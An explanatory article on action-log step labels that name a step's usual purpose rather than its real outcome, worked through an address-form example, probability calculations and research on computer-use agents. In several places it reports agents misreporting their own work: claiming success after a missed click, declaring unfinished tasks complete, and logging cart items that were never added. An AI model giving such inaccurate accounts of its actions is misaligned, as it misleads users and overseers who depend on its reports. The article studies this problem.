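# Step labels that name a typical purpose instead of the actual one

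## What does it mean for a step label to name a typical purpose?

Software that operates a computer for someone, or records what someone does on one, usually keeps an action log, which is a time-ordered record of single operations (clicks, keystrokes, page loads, commands), sometimes with a screenshot beside each. Few people want to read a raw log. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with a screen, mouse and keyboard, the runs average 55.1 logged actions, the longest has 149, and 51.0% of all actions are plain clicks. So the software groups consecutive entries into steps and gives each a step label, a short phrase such as "Searched for flights" or "Updated delivery address". The labeller, which writes these phrases, can be a template (a fixed rule that turns a pattern of actions into a set phrase), a language model that takes the log as input, or the agent itself.

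A step label names a typical purpose when it describes what actions of that kind usually achieve and would be the same if this run had gone differently. Most such labels are true because most runs go as usual, but they are still poor reports.

Process recordings have the plainest labels. Steps Recorder, a Windows tool that Microsoft is retiring, captures screenshots with a line of text for each action so that support staff can reproduce a fault, according to Microsoft's *Steps Recorder deprecation*. O'Reilly's *Steps Recorder*, from a Windows 8.1 manual, gives the sample line "User left-click on 'File Explorer' button". Microsoft warns people who send such recordings to its support desk that the recorder leaves out whatever they type.

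Agent interfaces also describe an agent's steps to the user. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action and a summary of the actions in any plan step the user collapses. They call everything such an interface shows about a run a trace. *Atlas* (2026), a viewer for long runs by research agents, has a card for each agent turn that shows what the agent did and how the step was intended to contribute to the research goal. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an agent with its own computer, and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT agent that can complete tasks using its own computer* mentions that it narrated its work on screen. OpenAI has since withdrawn that agent, and its help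 page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs people to ChatGPT Work.

Activity histories let people look up what they did on a device some time ago. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) lists such recall among the benefits of its method, which uses small language models to turn a user's trajectory (the sequence of screens and actions in one run) into a short statement of what the user wanted.

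### One form, four runs

Suppose someone opens an address form in an online shop, types an address and clicks Save. The step label reads "Updated delivery address". Any of these four logs could have this label.

```
RUN A   (stored beforehand: 5 Hill Road, 40233)
10:02:11  click      "Edit delivery address"
10:02:12  page load  address form
10:02:31  type       "12 Mill Lane, 40517"
10:02:34  click      "Save"
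10:02:35  page load  account page, "Address saved"
```

RUN B   (stored beforehand: 5 Hill Road, 40233)
10:02:11  click      "Edit delivery address"
10:02:12  page load  address form
10:02:31  type       "12 Mill Lane"
10:02:34  click      "Save"
10:02:35  page load  address form, "Enter a postcode"

RUN C   (stored beforehand: 12 Mill Lane, 40517)
10:02:11  click      "Edit delivery address"
10:02:12  page load  address form
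10:02:31  type       "12 Mill Lane, 40517"
10:02:34  click      "Save"
10:02:35  page load  account page, "Address saved"

RUN D   (stored beforehand: 5 Hill Road, 40233)
10:02:11  click      "Edit delivery address"
10:02:12  page load  address form
10:02:31  type       "12 Mill Lane, 40517"
10:02:34  click      "Save"
10:02:35  page load  account page, "Address saved"
10:02:41  page load  basket, "Delivery: 14.90"
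10:02:58  click      "Edit delivery address"
10:02:59  page load  address form
10:03:10  type       "5 Hill Road, 40233"
10:03:12  click      "Save"
10:03:13  page load  account page, "Address saved"
```

In run A the label is right. The shop had one address on file and now has another.

The label is wrong about the outcome of run B. The shop rejected the form because it had no postcode, and the next parcel will go to Hill Road.

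Run C is less obvious. Every operation succeeded and the shop displayed "Address saved", but the address on file is the same as before. "Updated" implies that the address changed, so a reader who wants to know when it changed, perhaps because a parcel went astray last week, will get a wrong date from the label. This is true even if the shop did write something to its database, as it may well have.

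In run D the label describes the effect correctly, because the address had changed by 10:02:35. But the person only wanted to know what delivery to Mill Lane would cost, and put the old address back after looking. If the second save gets its own label, the reader sees "Updated delivery address" twice, which is accurate but doesn't show that the person was checking a price.

Whether a label fits depends largely on where the step ends. The log has to be cut into steps before anyone can label them, and cutting is a separate task from naming. *Discovering executable routine specifications from user interaction logs* (2021), for instance, starts a segment at an action that the log later loops back to, ends it at the action the log loops back from, and produces a list of unnamed segments. If the cut in run D had fallen after the second Save, the step would contain both changes and have no net effect,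 so "Updated delivery address" would be hard to defend even as a statement of the outcome.

This difficulty also arises in practice. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an automatic labeller called MAP and compared its output with human annotation. They inspected 136 procedure-level errors. MAP had grouped the entries differently from the annotator in 93.4% of them, and had drawn the same boundaries but given the procedure a different name in the other 6.6%.

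### Operation, outcome and purpose

The label fits some of the four runs better than others because a step label can state an operation, an outcome or a purpose. The operation is what the person or agent did to the interface. The outcome is what those actions changed, or failed to change, in this run. The purpose is what the actions were for in this run. All three are listed below for the first save in each log.

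| Run | Operation | Outcome | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Typed an address, clicked Save | Address on file changed to Mill Lane | Have parcels go to Mill Lane |
| B | Typed an address, clicked Save | No change; the shop rejected the form | Have parcels go to Mill Lane |
| C | Typed an address, clicked Save | No change; Mill Lane was already on file | Have parcels go to Mill Lane |
| D | Typed an address, clicked Save | Address on file changed to Mill Lane | See the delivery charge |

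A purposeful action is distinct from the operation that carries it out. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) traces this distinction to activity theory, a school of psychology, and to a 1978 book by Alexei Leontiev. MAP divides things more finely, with separate entries for the input itself, its effect on the element under the cursor, and the consequence. When a click on a button closes a dialog box, the click on the button is one entry and the closing of the box is another. The method (a procedure such as editing or searching) and the goal are above these.

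An operation and its purpose can vary independently. As Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point out, clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S are different operations that accomplish the same thing, while the same click on a check box may be part of filtering products or filling in a form. Even a complete record of what happened in the interface therefore does not establish why it happened.

Some operations have no visible outcome. In the logs that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues analysed, 4.3% of sighted users' actions had no recorded consequence, compared with 21.1% for blind users, who worked with screen readers. For AI agents, the figures were 5.7% with mouse and keyboard and 16.7% with a screen reader. Some of these actions may still have had an effect, since a keypress can move a screen reader's focus without being logged. But anyone who infers the outcome from the operation alone will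 sometimes describe a change that never took place.

Purpose is harder to determine than outcome. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a traveller who may have picked a flight for its price or for its departure time. The trajectory is the same either way. They cite earlier work in which people wrote down the intent behind recorded trajectories, and their descriptions matched in only 80% of cases on the web and 76% on phones. Run D has the same problem. The table gives its purpose as seeing the delivery charge because the example stipulates it. Someone who meant to send the parcel to Mill Lane, but changed their mind on seeing the 14.90 charge, would have left an identical log.

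Sometimes the purpose is recorded but the outcome is missing. Cohen and colleagues describe a task from a public collection of phone recordings, "Delete all emails from sender X", where X had sent no emails. Nobody could infer that goal from the recording. A label copied from the instruction would state the purpose correctly but lead a reader to believe that emails had been deleted.

Everyday verbs such as "updated", "sent" and "booked" make it easy to confuse an attempt, its success and the reason for it, because one word covers all three. When a list gives each step only one phrase, the reader has to take that phrase for the point of the step. "Updated delivery address" is worded as an outcome, but in run D it also appears where a statement of purpose would go, so it misleads even though it is true.

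### The defining test

A step label names a typical purpose if it would read the same for the same operations even if the rest of the run had gone differently, and if it states something that would then be false or irrelevant. For example, the shop might have rejected the form, the address might already have been on file, or the person might have wanted something else.

The second condition matters because "Clicked Save" would read the same in all four runs, as would the automatic text of Steps Recorder, and neither would be faulty. Both state only the operation, which the four runs share. (The recorder's screenshots would differ, so a patient reader could still find the rejected form in run B.) A label is faulty when it states an outcome or a purpose but the labeller would have chosen the same words whatever the actual outcome or purpose was.

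A reader therefore can't tell from one label alone whether it names a typical purpose or the actual one. Two labellers could both write "Updated delivery address" for run A. The first uses the page that loads after the click, and would have written "Address form rejected" for run B. The second is a template that prints its phrase whenever someone opens the form, types and clicks Save. Only the second fails the test, but telling them apart requires other runs, or at least knowing what information each labeller had.

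In a real case, Li and colleagues labelled the actions of a retailer's customer-service agent. One of their labels, EXECUTE_AUTHORIZED_MUTATION, is for making an authorised change to an order or account. To check the language models that did the labelling, they also wrote a simple rule that assigns this label based on the name of the software function the agent called. The rule ignores the conversation, so it would assign the same label even if the customer had refused the change. Li and colleagues state that "authorized" in the rule's output does not verify consent.

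In the paired trial, two separate runs of the language model each used that label 55 times, for the same steps. This suggests the labelling is consistent, but it isn't evidence that the customers had consented, because two runs with the same tendency will agree even where it leads to the wrong label.

A label can therefore be correct and still be uninformative. An "Open" sign that nobody ever turns round is accurate for most of the working day, but it is no use to anyone who wants to know whether the shop is open. Let *S* be the event that the shop stored a new address and *L* the event that the label reads "Updated delivery address". If a labeller prints that phrase after every such sequence, then P(*L* | *S*) = P(*L* | not *S*) = 1, and by Bayes' rule P(*S* | *L*) = P(*S*). Reading the label therefore adds nothing to the base rate, which is how often such a sequence ends in a new address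 across all runs.

A labeller can score well by always assuming the usual outcome if that outcome is common enough. The shares published in *OSWorld-Pro* imply that agents completed about 85% of the subgoals they attempted. A labeller that marked every attempted subgoal "completed" without looking at the screen would therefore have scored about 85%, and all its errors would have been on subgoals the agent did not complete.

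This makes the test stricter than requiring the label to be true. Cohen and colleagues call a description of a user's intent faithful when it contains only things that actually occur in the trajectory. "Updated delivery address" is faithful to run A in that sense, whatever the labeller took into account. To pass the test, the label must also be based on this run, rather than on the usual ending suggested by a pattern of actions or by similar sequences a language model has learned.

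A typical-purpose label also differs from a random invention. If the step in run B were labelled "Cancelled gym membership", the reader would notice the mismatch, since nothing nearby has to do with a gym. "Updated delivery address" fits the entries around it because it is what normally belongs there. The difference is one of degree. Four of the 20 outputs that Cohen and colleagues examined by hand contained invented details, such as the selection of an item that the user had not selected, and such inventions can look ordinary. But typical-purpose errors all lean towards the usual case, rather than varying at random as inventions do, so one could write the label for run B before the run took place.

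Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a participant in their study miss a similar error. The participant had Magentic-UI order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, three items had been added to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two. We can't tell from one run whether the log line reflected how such orders usually go or came from some other error, but it would have looked the same on the screen either way.

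## How do templates, plans and language models come to name the usual purpose?

A labeller can report a run's outcome only if it has evidence of that outcome when it writes the label. Often it has none. A template may have no condition that depends on the outcome, and an agent often describes a command before running it. Even when a language model has the evidence, such as a screenshot, it may still write the usual phrase, either because that phrase is more likely or because the model learned in training to fill gaps.

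### Templates

This rule would produce the label in the address example:

```
IF    the page is an address form
AND   the user typed into at least one field
AND   the user clicked a button named "Save"
THEN  label = "Updated delivery address"
```

All three conditions hold at 10:02:34 in each of runs A to D, and again at 10:03:12 in run D, so the rule prints the same phrase five times. No condition depends on anything after the click, so what the shop did next cannot change the phrase. Whoever wrote the rule chose the words once, perhaps years before the run, and had to choose them for the usual case.

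Adding a condition such as "AND the next page contains 'Address saved'" would keep the label off run B, but not off runs C and D, where the shop displayed the same message. To keep it off run C, the rule must include the address that was on file beforehand, so the software would have to save the contents of the form as it first loaded. Run D's log is identical to run A's up to and including the first "Address saved", so no condition on those entries can separate the two.

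The extra condition also causes problems, because shops word their confirmations differently and some just return to the account page. A rule that requires "Address saved" misses successful saves on those sites, so somebody has to write a new version for each one. The rule without the condition works on every site and is usually right, so people are strongly tempted to leave it as it is.

Some recorders, like Steps Recorder, avoid the problem by naming only the operation. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source project for training agents that use computers, describes a recorder that runs in the background while people demonstrate tasks on their own machines. A typical task produces thousands of mouse movements, scrolls and key presses, which fixed rules reduce to a shorter list of actions. The rules keep only the start and end of a mouse movement, add up successive scrolls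 in one direction, join consecutive key presses into a string of text, and turn a combination such as Ctrl+C into a single "hotkey" action. Demonstrations in the dataset average 18.6 steps. Cohen and colleagues also name only the operation, and give their models the user's actions in a fixed form, "[element name] click".

A step label can imply an outcome once it says more than which keys were pressed. In one training example in *OpenCUA*, a step where someone presses Ctrl+C is described as "Press Ctrl+C to copy the selected word", followed by the word itself, "Travelers". Ctrl+C normally copies, and it probably did here. But if the selection had been lost a moment earlier, "hotkey Ctrl+C" would still be accurate, while the description would mislead a reader who took it as a record of what happened. A language model wrote that description, though a template could have produced it just as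 easily.

### Labels written before the action

Coding agents, which write and run commands in a terminal, often supply a label with each command. In Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, the model must fill in a field for the command and can add a description, which the user sees when the software asks for confirmation (Google, *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*). Another version of the same page defines the description as a brief account of the command's "purpose". Hoxha, in *chore*, a small change to the source code of a coding agent called Crush, told the model that the description is required. The instruction for that field is to say what the command does in about 30 characters.

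Suppose the agent sends a command to install some software packages, with the description "Install dependencies". The model writes both before the terminal has returned anything. If the installation then stops with a network error, the description stays the same. It was a good request for permission, since a purpose can be known in advance. It becomes a bad report if the interface keeps it as the heading of the finished step, and a worse one if someone puts headings in the past tense, making it "Installed dependencies". Thirty characters also leave little room for a qualification.

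Plan steps work in the same way, except that a step may be written before dozens of actions rather than one, including whatever the agent does after its first attempt fails. When an agent writes a plan first, an interface can group the actions under the plan's steps and reuse their wording as headings. Runs A and B would then both have the heading "Change the delivery address". Magentic-UI at least adds a summary of the actions to the heading.

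Labels written before a step is carried out often state its purpose better than any label written afterwards. If an agent had carried out run D on instructions to find out what delivery to Mill Lane costs, its plan might well have contained "Check the delivery charge for Mill Lane". A labeller working from the log alone could not be sure that this was the purpose. However, a label written beforehand does not include the outcome.

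A step's description may not even match the operation performed. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model called OpenCUA-32B predicted the next action in recorded tasks from professional desktop software. A human annotator judged 576 predictions and found that the kind of action and its parameters suited the situation in 85.9% of them. Of the 372 predictions that involved a position on the screen, only 52.4% pointed at the right element. A description such as "Click the Save button" can therefore be right about what the model intended even though the click landed on the button beside it. OpenCUA-32B is a 2025 model and the software was hard, so this share shouldn't be taken as current. Newer agents presumably misplace fewer clicks, since on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 34.8% for OpenCUA-32B, while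 *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) reports 86.2% for a newer agent.

Agents also keep these early descriptions for their own use. At each step, the model in *OpenCUA* writes a thought, then an "Action" line in plain language, then the code that moves the mouse or presses the keys. Because the Action line is short, *OpenCUA* keeps only that line as the text record for later steps, along with the last three screenshots.

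In one complete published run, the agent has to install a browser extension from a folder on the desktop. At the second step, the agent's thought predicts that clicking "Extensions" in the Chrome menu will lead to the page for managing extensions, and the Action line gives access to extension management as the purpose of the click. The click actually opened a submenu with two entries. The next thought correctly mentions the submenu but then adds, "This is the expected result of the previous action," although the agent had predicted something else. The mistake did no harm, because the next click, on "Manage Extensions", opened the page. But the Action line for the second step kept its original wording, so someone reading only the Action lines would think the agent reached the page one click earlier than it did.

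Similarly, in the Ctrl+C example, the thought two steps later includes a progress list with copying the word to the clipboard ticked off. A screenshot can't show a clipboard, so the only grounds for the tick are the keypress and the line that gave copying as its purpose.

In long runs, an agent's text stays in its history longer than its screenshots do. *Qwen-CUA* allows at most 20 screenshots in the agent's working history. Whenever the count exceeds 20, the software replaces the ten oldest with a fixed placeholder but keeps the reasoning and actions for those steps. Under that rule, a run of 55 steps, about the average in *OSWorld-Pro*, ends with 15 screenshots and 40 placeholders. If the agent then has to tell its user what it did, it has only its own earlier text for the first 40 steps, and it wrote much of that text before it took the actions.

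This is less bad than it sounds because *Qwen-CUA* keeps the reasoning at each step, which usually comments on the result of the step before. The *OpenCUA* design drops that reasoning. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the thoughts of earlier steps as well, but found no improvement in task success. They suspect that the longer texts introduce invented details that distract the model.

### Language models and the base rate

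A language model that labels a run after it ends can use the outcome, but only if the software includes it in the model's input.

Suppose that 90% of all sequences in which someone types an address and clicks Save end with a new address on file, and that the labeller receives only the actions. Every such run then has the same 0.9 probability of success. To be right as often as possible with one phrase per run, the labeller should write "Updated delivery address" every time, which will be right in 90% of runs and wrong in every failure. It can't do better with this input. If it wrote "Address form rejected" in a random tenth of the runs to match the failure rate, it would be right in only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. So a sensible labeller will name the typical purpose if it receives only the actions.

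Now add a screenshot of the page after the click. Say an error message appears on it in 80% of failures. In the other 20% the message may be further down the page, or the shop may display none. Say one also appears in 2% of successes, because shops sometimes show warnings about other matters, such as an expired card. With *S* for "the shop stored a new address" and *E* for "an error message is on the screen", Bayes' rule gives:

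P(*S* | *E*) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.098 ≈ 0.18

P(*S* | not *E*) = (0.98 × 0.9) / (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.882 / 0.902 ≈ 0.98

The probability of success falls from 90% to about 18% if there is a message and rises to about 98% if there isn't. It may be easier to see in a thousand runs:

| | Error message | No error message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address stored | 18 | 882 | 900 |
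| Not stored | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

A labeller that writes "Address form rejected" when there is a message and "Updated delivery address" when there isn't will be right in 962 runs instead of 900. More importantly, it reports 80 of the 100 failures, whereas the labeller without the screenshot reported none. It still gives the other 20 failures the usual label, and it wrongly labels 18 successful updates as rejected.

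The result depends heavily on the base rate of success. In this example, a message is 40 times as likely after a failure as after a success (0.80 against 0.02). The odds of failure are 1 to 9 before the labeller considers the screenshot, and the message raises them to 40 to 9. If 99% of such sequences succeeded, the odds would start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 40 to 99. Success would still be 71% likely, and a labeller that picks the likelier phrase would write "Updated delivery address" with an error message on the screen. This happens whenever the base rate is above 40/41, or about 97.6%. Real messages are often much stronger evidence than this. For example, "Enter a postcode" beside an empty field hardly ever follows a successful save.

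A model can also give the message too little weight. Even at the original base rate of 90%, if it treated the message as only five times as likely after a failure as after a success, it would put the chance of success at 9 in 14, or 64%, and the label would stay the same.

In run C, the screenshot after the click doesn't change the probabilities, because the shop displays "Address saved" whether or not the address was already on file. A screenshot of the form before the person typed would settle the question. In run D, no screenshot taken up to the first save would settle the purpose of that save.

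Language models don't do this calculation explicitly. They learn to produce probable continuations, and when the input doesn't settle which phrase is right, the probable phrase is the common one. Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) encountered something similar in *SummAct*. Their system describes a user's intention from a list of actions, each with the element's type and name, the operation and any value the user chose. It gets no picture of the screen. A language model first groups the actions into sub-goals, guided by five expert-annotated examples. A fine-tuned model (one trained further on examples of the task) then writes a sentence about the whole.

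In preliminary experiments, ordinary fine-tuning produced summaries that left out the names and values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on frequent patterns of general language instead of the details in the actions. In their example of a booking site, some users select one guest and others select more, but the summary for all of them is "finding a hotel room". That label is true of every user, so it is milder than calling a rejected form an update, but it leaves out what each user chose. To address this, they gave double weight in training to the words that carry such details. The complete system scored up to 21.9% higher than versions with parts removed on a measure of similarity to the reference intentions. That measure doesn't show whether a label would change if the action failed.

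### What incomplete inputs teach a model

Cohen and colleagues found a more specific cause in the examples used for fine-tuning. Their method infers what a user wanted in two stages.

In the first stage, a model summarises each interaction separately. It receives the screenshot and the action, along with the interactions just before and after. It returns a list of relevant details on the screen, a list of what the user did, and a third field, "speculative intent", for any interpretation it adds. The software discards this third field before the second stage. Cohen and colleagues arrived at this design after simpler instructions failed. The model left out crucial details when they asked for concise summaries, and when they asked for comprehensive ones that included the user's intent, it speculated so much that it could hinder the next stage.

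The second stage uses all the summaries to produce a statement of the overall intent. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a model for this, with the summaries as input and the demonstrator's original goal as the target. At first, the model added details that were not in the summaries. They traced this to the training pairs, in which the summaries were sometimes incomplete but the targets were always complete, so the model learned to sometimes add information.

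Suppose a demonstrator had to book a table for two at seven o'clock, and the first stage left out the time. The target still contains "seven o'clock". The model can't get the time from its input, so it can only get closer to the target by guessing, and a popular dinner time is the best guess. Over hundreds of such examples, the model learns to guess the usual detail as part of the task.

Their remedy was to clean the targets. A large language model sorted the facts in each target into those present in the summaries and those absent, and rewrote the target without the absent ones. To measure the effect, Cohen and colleagues broke each predicted intent and each true intent into single facts. Precision is the share of predicted facts that are also in the true intent, recall is the share of true facts that the prediction captures, and F1 combines the two. These are the results for Gemini 1.5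 Flash 8B, a small Google model, on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on websites:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Targets not cleaned | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| Free-form summaries in stage one | 0.791 | 0.737 | 0.731 |
| No neighbouring interactions in stage one | 0.794 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| No fine-tuning in stage two | 0.719 | 0.802 | 0.724 |

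Without cleaned targets, precision fell from 0.814 to 0.756 and recall rose from 0.746 to 0.773. Cohen and colleagues take the rise in recall as a sign that the cleaning could be better, presumably because it removes some facts it should keep. Recall may also have risen because a guess that matches the true intent counts as a captured fact, just as a detail taken from the log does. A model that fills gaps with usual details therefore gets credit whenever the usual case was the actual one.

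The difference hardly affects F1, which changed by 0.014. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.016 that Cohen and colleagues observed when they repeated the scoring, which uses a language model. A developer who watched only F1 could easily leave the targets as they were.

Even with cleaned targets, the second stage hallucinated 8% of the facts in the predicted intents. Of the remaining facts, 20% were in the summaries but not in the true intent, because they were wrong or irrelevant. So more of the errors came from the first stage than from the second.

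Removing the neighbouring interactions lowered both precision and recall. This result is relevant to outcomes because the interaction after a click includes the screen where a rejected form would appear. But the experiment removed the earlier and later interactions together, so it doesn't show how much the later screen contributed.

Some targets named goals that the user never reached. AndroidControl, a collection of 15,283 recorded phone tasks, was built without having annotators check that each recording matched its instruction. The instruction to delete emails that didn't exist comes from this collection. Cohen and colleagues had experts write new intents for 100 of the recordings. When scored against the experts' intents instead of the original ones, the two-stage method's F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.701, while the F1 of a model fine-tuned directly on the original labels rose only from 0.565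 to 0.590. From the change in recall, they conclude that many facts in the original labels never came true in the recordings, or couldn't have. A model trained on such pairs learns to state the goal whether or not the user reached it.

Instructions can also lead a model to name the usual purpose. Under the second-stage prompt, the model must not add new information, but for long sessions in which the goal may have shifted, it must also give "the most plausible explanation for the user's actions". When the summaries are consistent with two explanations, the more plausible one is generally the more common.

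The experiments used two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and Qwen2 VL 7B, and a large one for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three date from 2024, so the 8% is a poor guide to what a current model would do. But the problem with the pairs lies in the data. Fine-tuning a newer model on incomplete logs and complete goals would give it the same incentive to guess, though a better first stage would leave fewer gaps.

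### Reasons written after the fact

Developers who train agents on human demonstrations face a related shortage, because the recordings show what people did but rarely why. When Wang and colleagues trained on screenshots and actions alone, the success rate was 4.4% on OSWorld, the original version of the desktop benchmark. So they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write a reason for every recorded action. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 15.3% with their detailed reasons, which include reflection on earlier mistakes, and 11.5% with a shorter style from previous work.

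The model that writes the reasons receives the goal, the history, the screenshots and, by design, the action the person took, with a red marker where they clicked. It has to infer a purpose from that action and write a first-person thought leading up to it, as if the action were still to come. Wang and colleagues prevent such foreknowledge in the agent being trained by choosing the screenshot for each click from before the mouse began to move, so that the agent can't infer where to click from the pointer's position.

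This is the inference described two sections ago, applied to purposes instead of outcomes. Many purposes may lead to the same click, and without further evidence the most common one is the best guess. Demonstrators supply an overall goal with each task, which narrows the choice considerably. But that goal may change afterwards, because another component rewrites vague goals into more precise ones that fit the task better.

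Wang and colleagues check the result of each action with a component they call the reflector. It compares the screenshots before and after the action, and checks whether the action was correct and whether the written description matches the screen and the code. If a step was wrong or redundant, the reflector explains why, and the model isn't trained on that step. If the step was correct, the reflector describes what changed. This should catch the rejected form in run B, and it might catch run C as redundant.

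If training skips the failed steps, the Action lines that the model learns to write probably come almost entirely from steps that worked, so "click X to open Y" is nearly always followed by Y opening in its training data. The model still learns about failure, because the thoughts at later steps discuss earlier mistakes. But it learns to mention a failure one step late, in thoughts that a list of step labels may not include.

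Nayak and colleagues use the same pipeline, with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for about 10,000 tasks that experts performed in 87 desktop applications. For each step, the model writes an observation of the screen, a chain of reasoning, a description of the action and a reflection on the outcome. These average 497 words per step, of which 194 are reasoning and about 18 describe the action. The log entry for a step may record only a click at a pair of coordinates, so the model has to base much of the text on the screen, the stated goal and whatever it has learned about why people usually click there.

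In *Qwen-CUA*, too, the annotators gave no detailed reasons. A model reconstructed them from the preceding steps, the current screen and the recorded action, and the team filtered out those inconsistent with the observed state or the demonstrated behaviour. Such a filter can reject a reason that contradicts the recording, such as cancelling an order when the person clicked Save, but it can't choose between two reasons that both fit. Price and departure time would both pass as reasons for the traveller's choice of flight, so the data would keep whichever one the model happened to write.

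This may not matter much for training an agent, because a plausible reason can teach it to pick a good flight as well as the true reason can. It matters when the agent goes on to supply plausible reasons in the text that an interface shows as a record of the run. At the first save in run D, for example, "I need to change the delivery address so that the parcel goes to Mill Lane" is consistent with every log entry and everything on the screen, so it would pass a check against them.

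## What does the label hide when an action fails, is redundant or serves another end?

A label that names a step's usual purpose is wrong when the actions failed, when they changed nothing because nothing needed changing, or when the person wanted a different result. In each case it hides a different fact from the reader, some much easier to recover from the log than others.

### When the action fails

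Some actions have no effect at all. Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *SCUBA*, tested agents on 300 tasks in Salesforce, a system in which companies keep their customer records. In one task the agent had to set up a queue, which involved selecting "Case" in one list and clicking an arrow button to move it to another. The agent clicked the word "Add" instead of the arrow. As a log, the moment would look roughly like this:

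```
click      "Case" in the list "Available Objects"
click      the word "Add" (the arrow is the button)
screen     "Selected Objects": none
```

The label for this would normally be "Added Case to the queue", and the reader would not learn that the second list is still empty.

The agent didn't learn it either. Its next thought began with "Perfect!", described the second list as no longer empty and moved on to adding a member to the queue. Dai and colleagues blame the history the software gives the agent, which includes all its past actions but only the latest screenshot, so a click that missed looks like any other. That can't be the whole explanation, because the latest screenshot must still have shown the empty list. Another agent also missed the button, but it is designed to check its previous action. It noted that "Case" had not moved, tried again and finished the task. This is one illustrative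 case with a model from 2025, with no figure for how often such failures happen.

The prompts in another project suggest that agents often assume success when they describe their actions. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains phone agents to notice their own mistakes. Recordings of successful runs contain hardly any mistakes, so a language model invents some. One kind leaves the screen unchanged, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page or tapping the name of a field instead of the field. The model must describe each invented action in the form "click <element> to <purpose>", and the prompt defines the purpose as the "direct purpose and expected outcome" of the click. A tap chosen because it does nothing would therefore get a description like "click the word 'Name' to enter a name".

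Wu and colleagues then insert the invented action into the recording and use a second prompt to have the model rewrite the agent's next thought to acknowledge the mistake. This prompt tells the model to remove passages like "I have successfully xxx", which refer to the step before the inserted one. That instruction suggests such passages aren't rare. In a third prompt, for a model that checks steps, they warn that the stated action is only the agent's purpose. The agent may state that it is clicking App A but click App B, because it can't tell which icon is which.

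In other failures, part of the work succeeds:

```
09:14:02  click      "Upload" (12 photos selected)
09:14:40  page load  album, "9 of 12 photos uploaded"
```

If three holiday photos fail to upload and the rest succeed, the obvious label is still "Uploaded holiday photos". The label isn't clearly false, since some photos did upload, but a reader who relies on it and deletes the originals loses those three. The same kind of failure occurred in the pizza order whose cart held fewer items than its log listed.

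Partial failures seem to be the most common kind of failure, at least in *OSWorld-Pro*. Its human annotators reviewed agents' runs on 305 desktop tasks, which the benchmark divides into 2,814 subgoals, each depending on earlier ones. For every step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether the environment allowed it, whether the step made observable progress (an attempt alone did not count) and whether it completed the subgoal.

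The published percentages are shares of subgoals, not of steps, tasks or labels. Each subgoal is counted once, by the furthest status it reached in the run. The third column below is recalculated without the subgoals the agent never attempted.

| Final status of the subgoal | Share of all subgoals | Share of attempted subgoals | Average steps spent on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 23.1% | | |
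| Attempted, but infeasible | 2.0% | 2.6% | 18.8 |
| Feasible, but no progress | 1.1% | 1.4% | 10.5 |
| Progress, but not completed | 8.4% | 10.9% | 18.7 |
| Completed | 65.3% | 85.0% | 6.2 |

Agents made some progress on nearly three quarters of the subgoals they attempted but didn't complete. A labeller that looks for any change on the screen would find one in most of these cases and might well mistake it for success.

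Agents also take more steps on subgoals they fail to complete. Multiplying the shares by the average number of steps suggests that about a third of all steps went into these subgoals, although they make up only 15% of those attempted. If an interface labels every action separately, more than 15% of its labels would therefore describe failed attempts. The 23.1% of subgoals that the agent never started also matter when an interface takes its headings from a plan, because it can then show headings for them.

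This gives an idea of how often the usual label would be wrong, but it doesn't measure how often labels actually are wrong. The share will fall as agents improve. When a language model scored various agents on the same benchmark, the best got credit for 93.2% of the feasible subgoals.

The label "configured the application" can hide more elaborate partial failures. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 install and configure 200 applications. An agent might fill an application with fake placeholder data or leave it at a setup wizard. A screenshot of the running software reveals at least the unfinished setup. Because the agents' claims about their work were not always reliable, Aggarwal and colleagues had a second agent check screenshots, logs and data against a list of requirements. They speculate that the first agent loses track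 of the remaining work after hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

They found agents stopping too early in ordinary tasks as well. On a set of long tasks that often need hundreds of steps, agents often declared the work complete when it wasn't. Having a separate model review each finished run and tell the agent what was missing raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 11.5% to 14.0%. This small gain doesn't show how many false claims the reviewer caught, because the agent still had to do the missing work.

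### When the request is impossible

Sometimes no action could have succeeded. The phone task to delete all emails from a sender who had sent none, which Cohen and colleagues found in AndroidControl, might leave a log like this:

```
11:30:12  type       "X" in the mail search box
11:30:14  page load  "No messages found"
```

A label taken from the instruction would be "Deleted emails from X". The reader wouldn't learn that there was nothing to delete, which may be the most useful fact in the run. Perhaps X writes from another address, and the emails the user wanted to delete are still in the mailbox.

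A check of the final state wouldn't show that the agent deleted nothing. The mailbox contains no emails from X, as the instruction required, but it contained none beforehand either. To detect this, the software has to compare the mailbox before and after, or at least check the search result.

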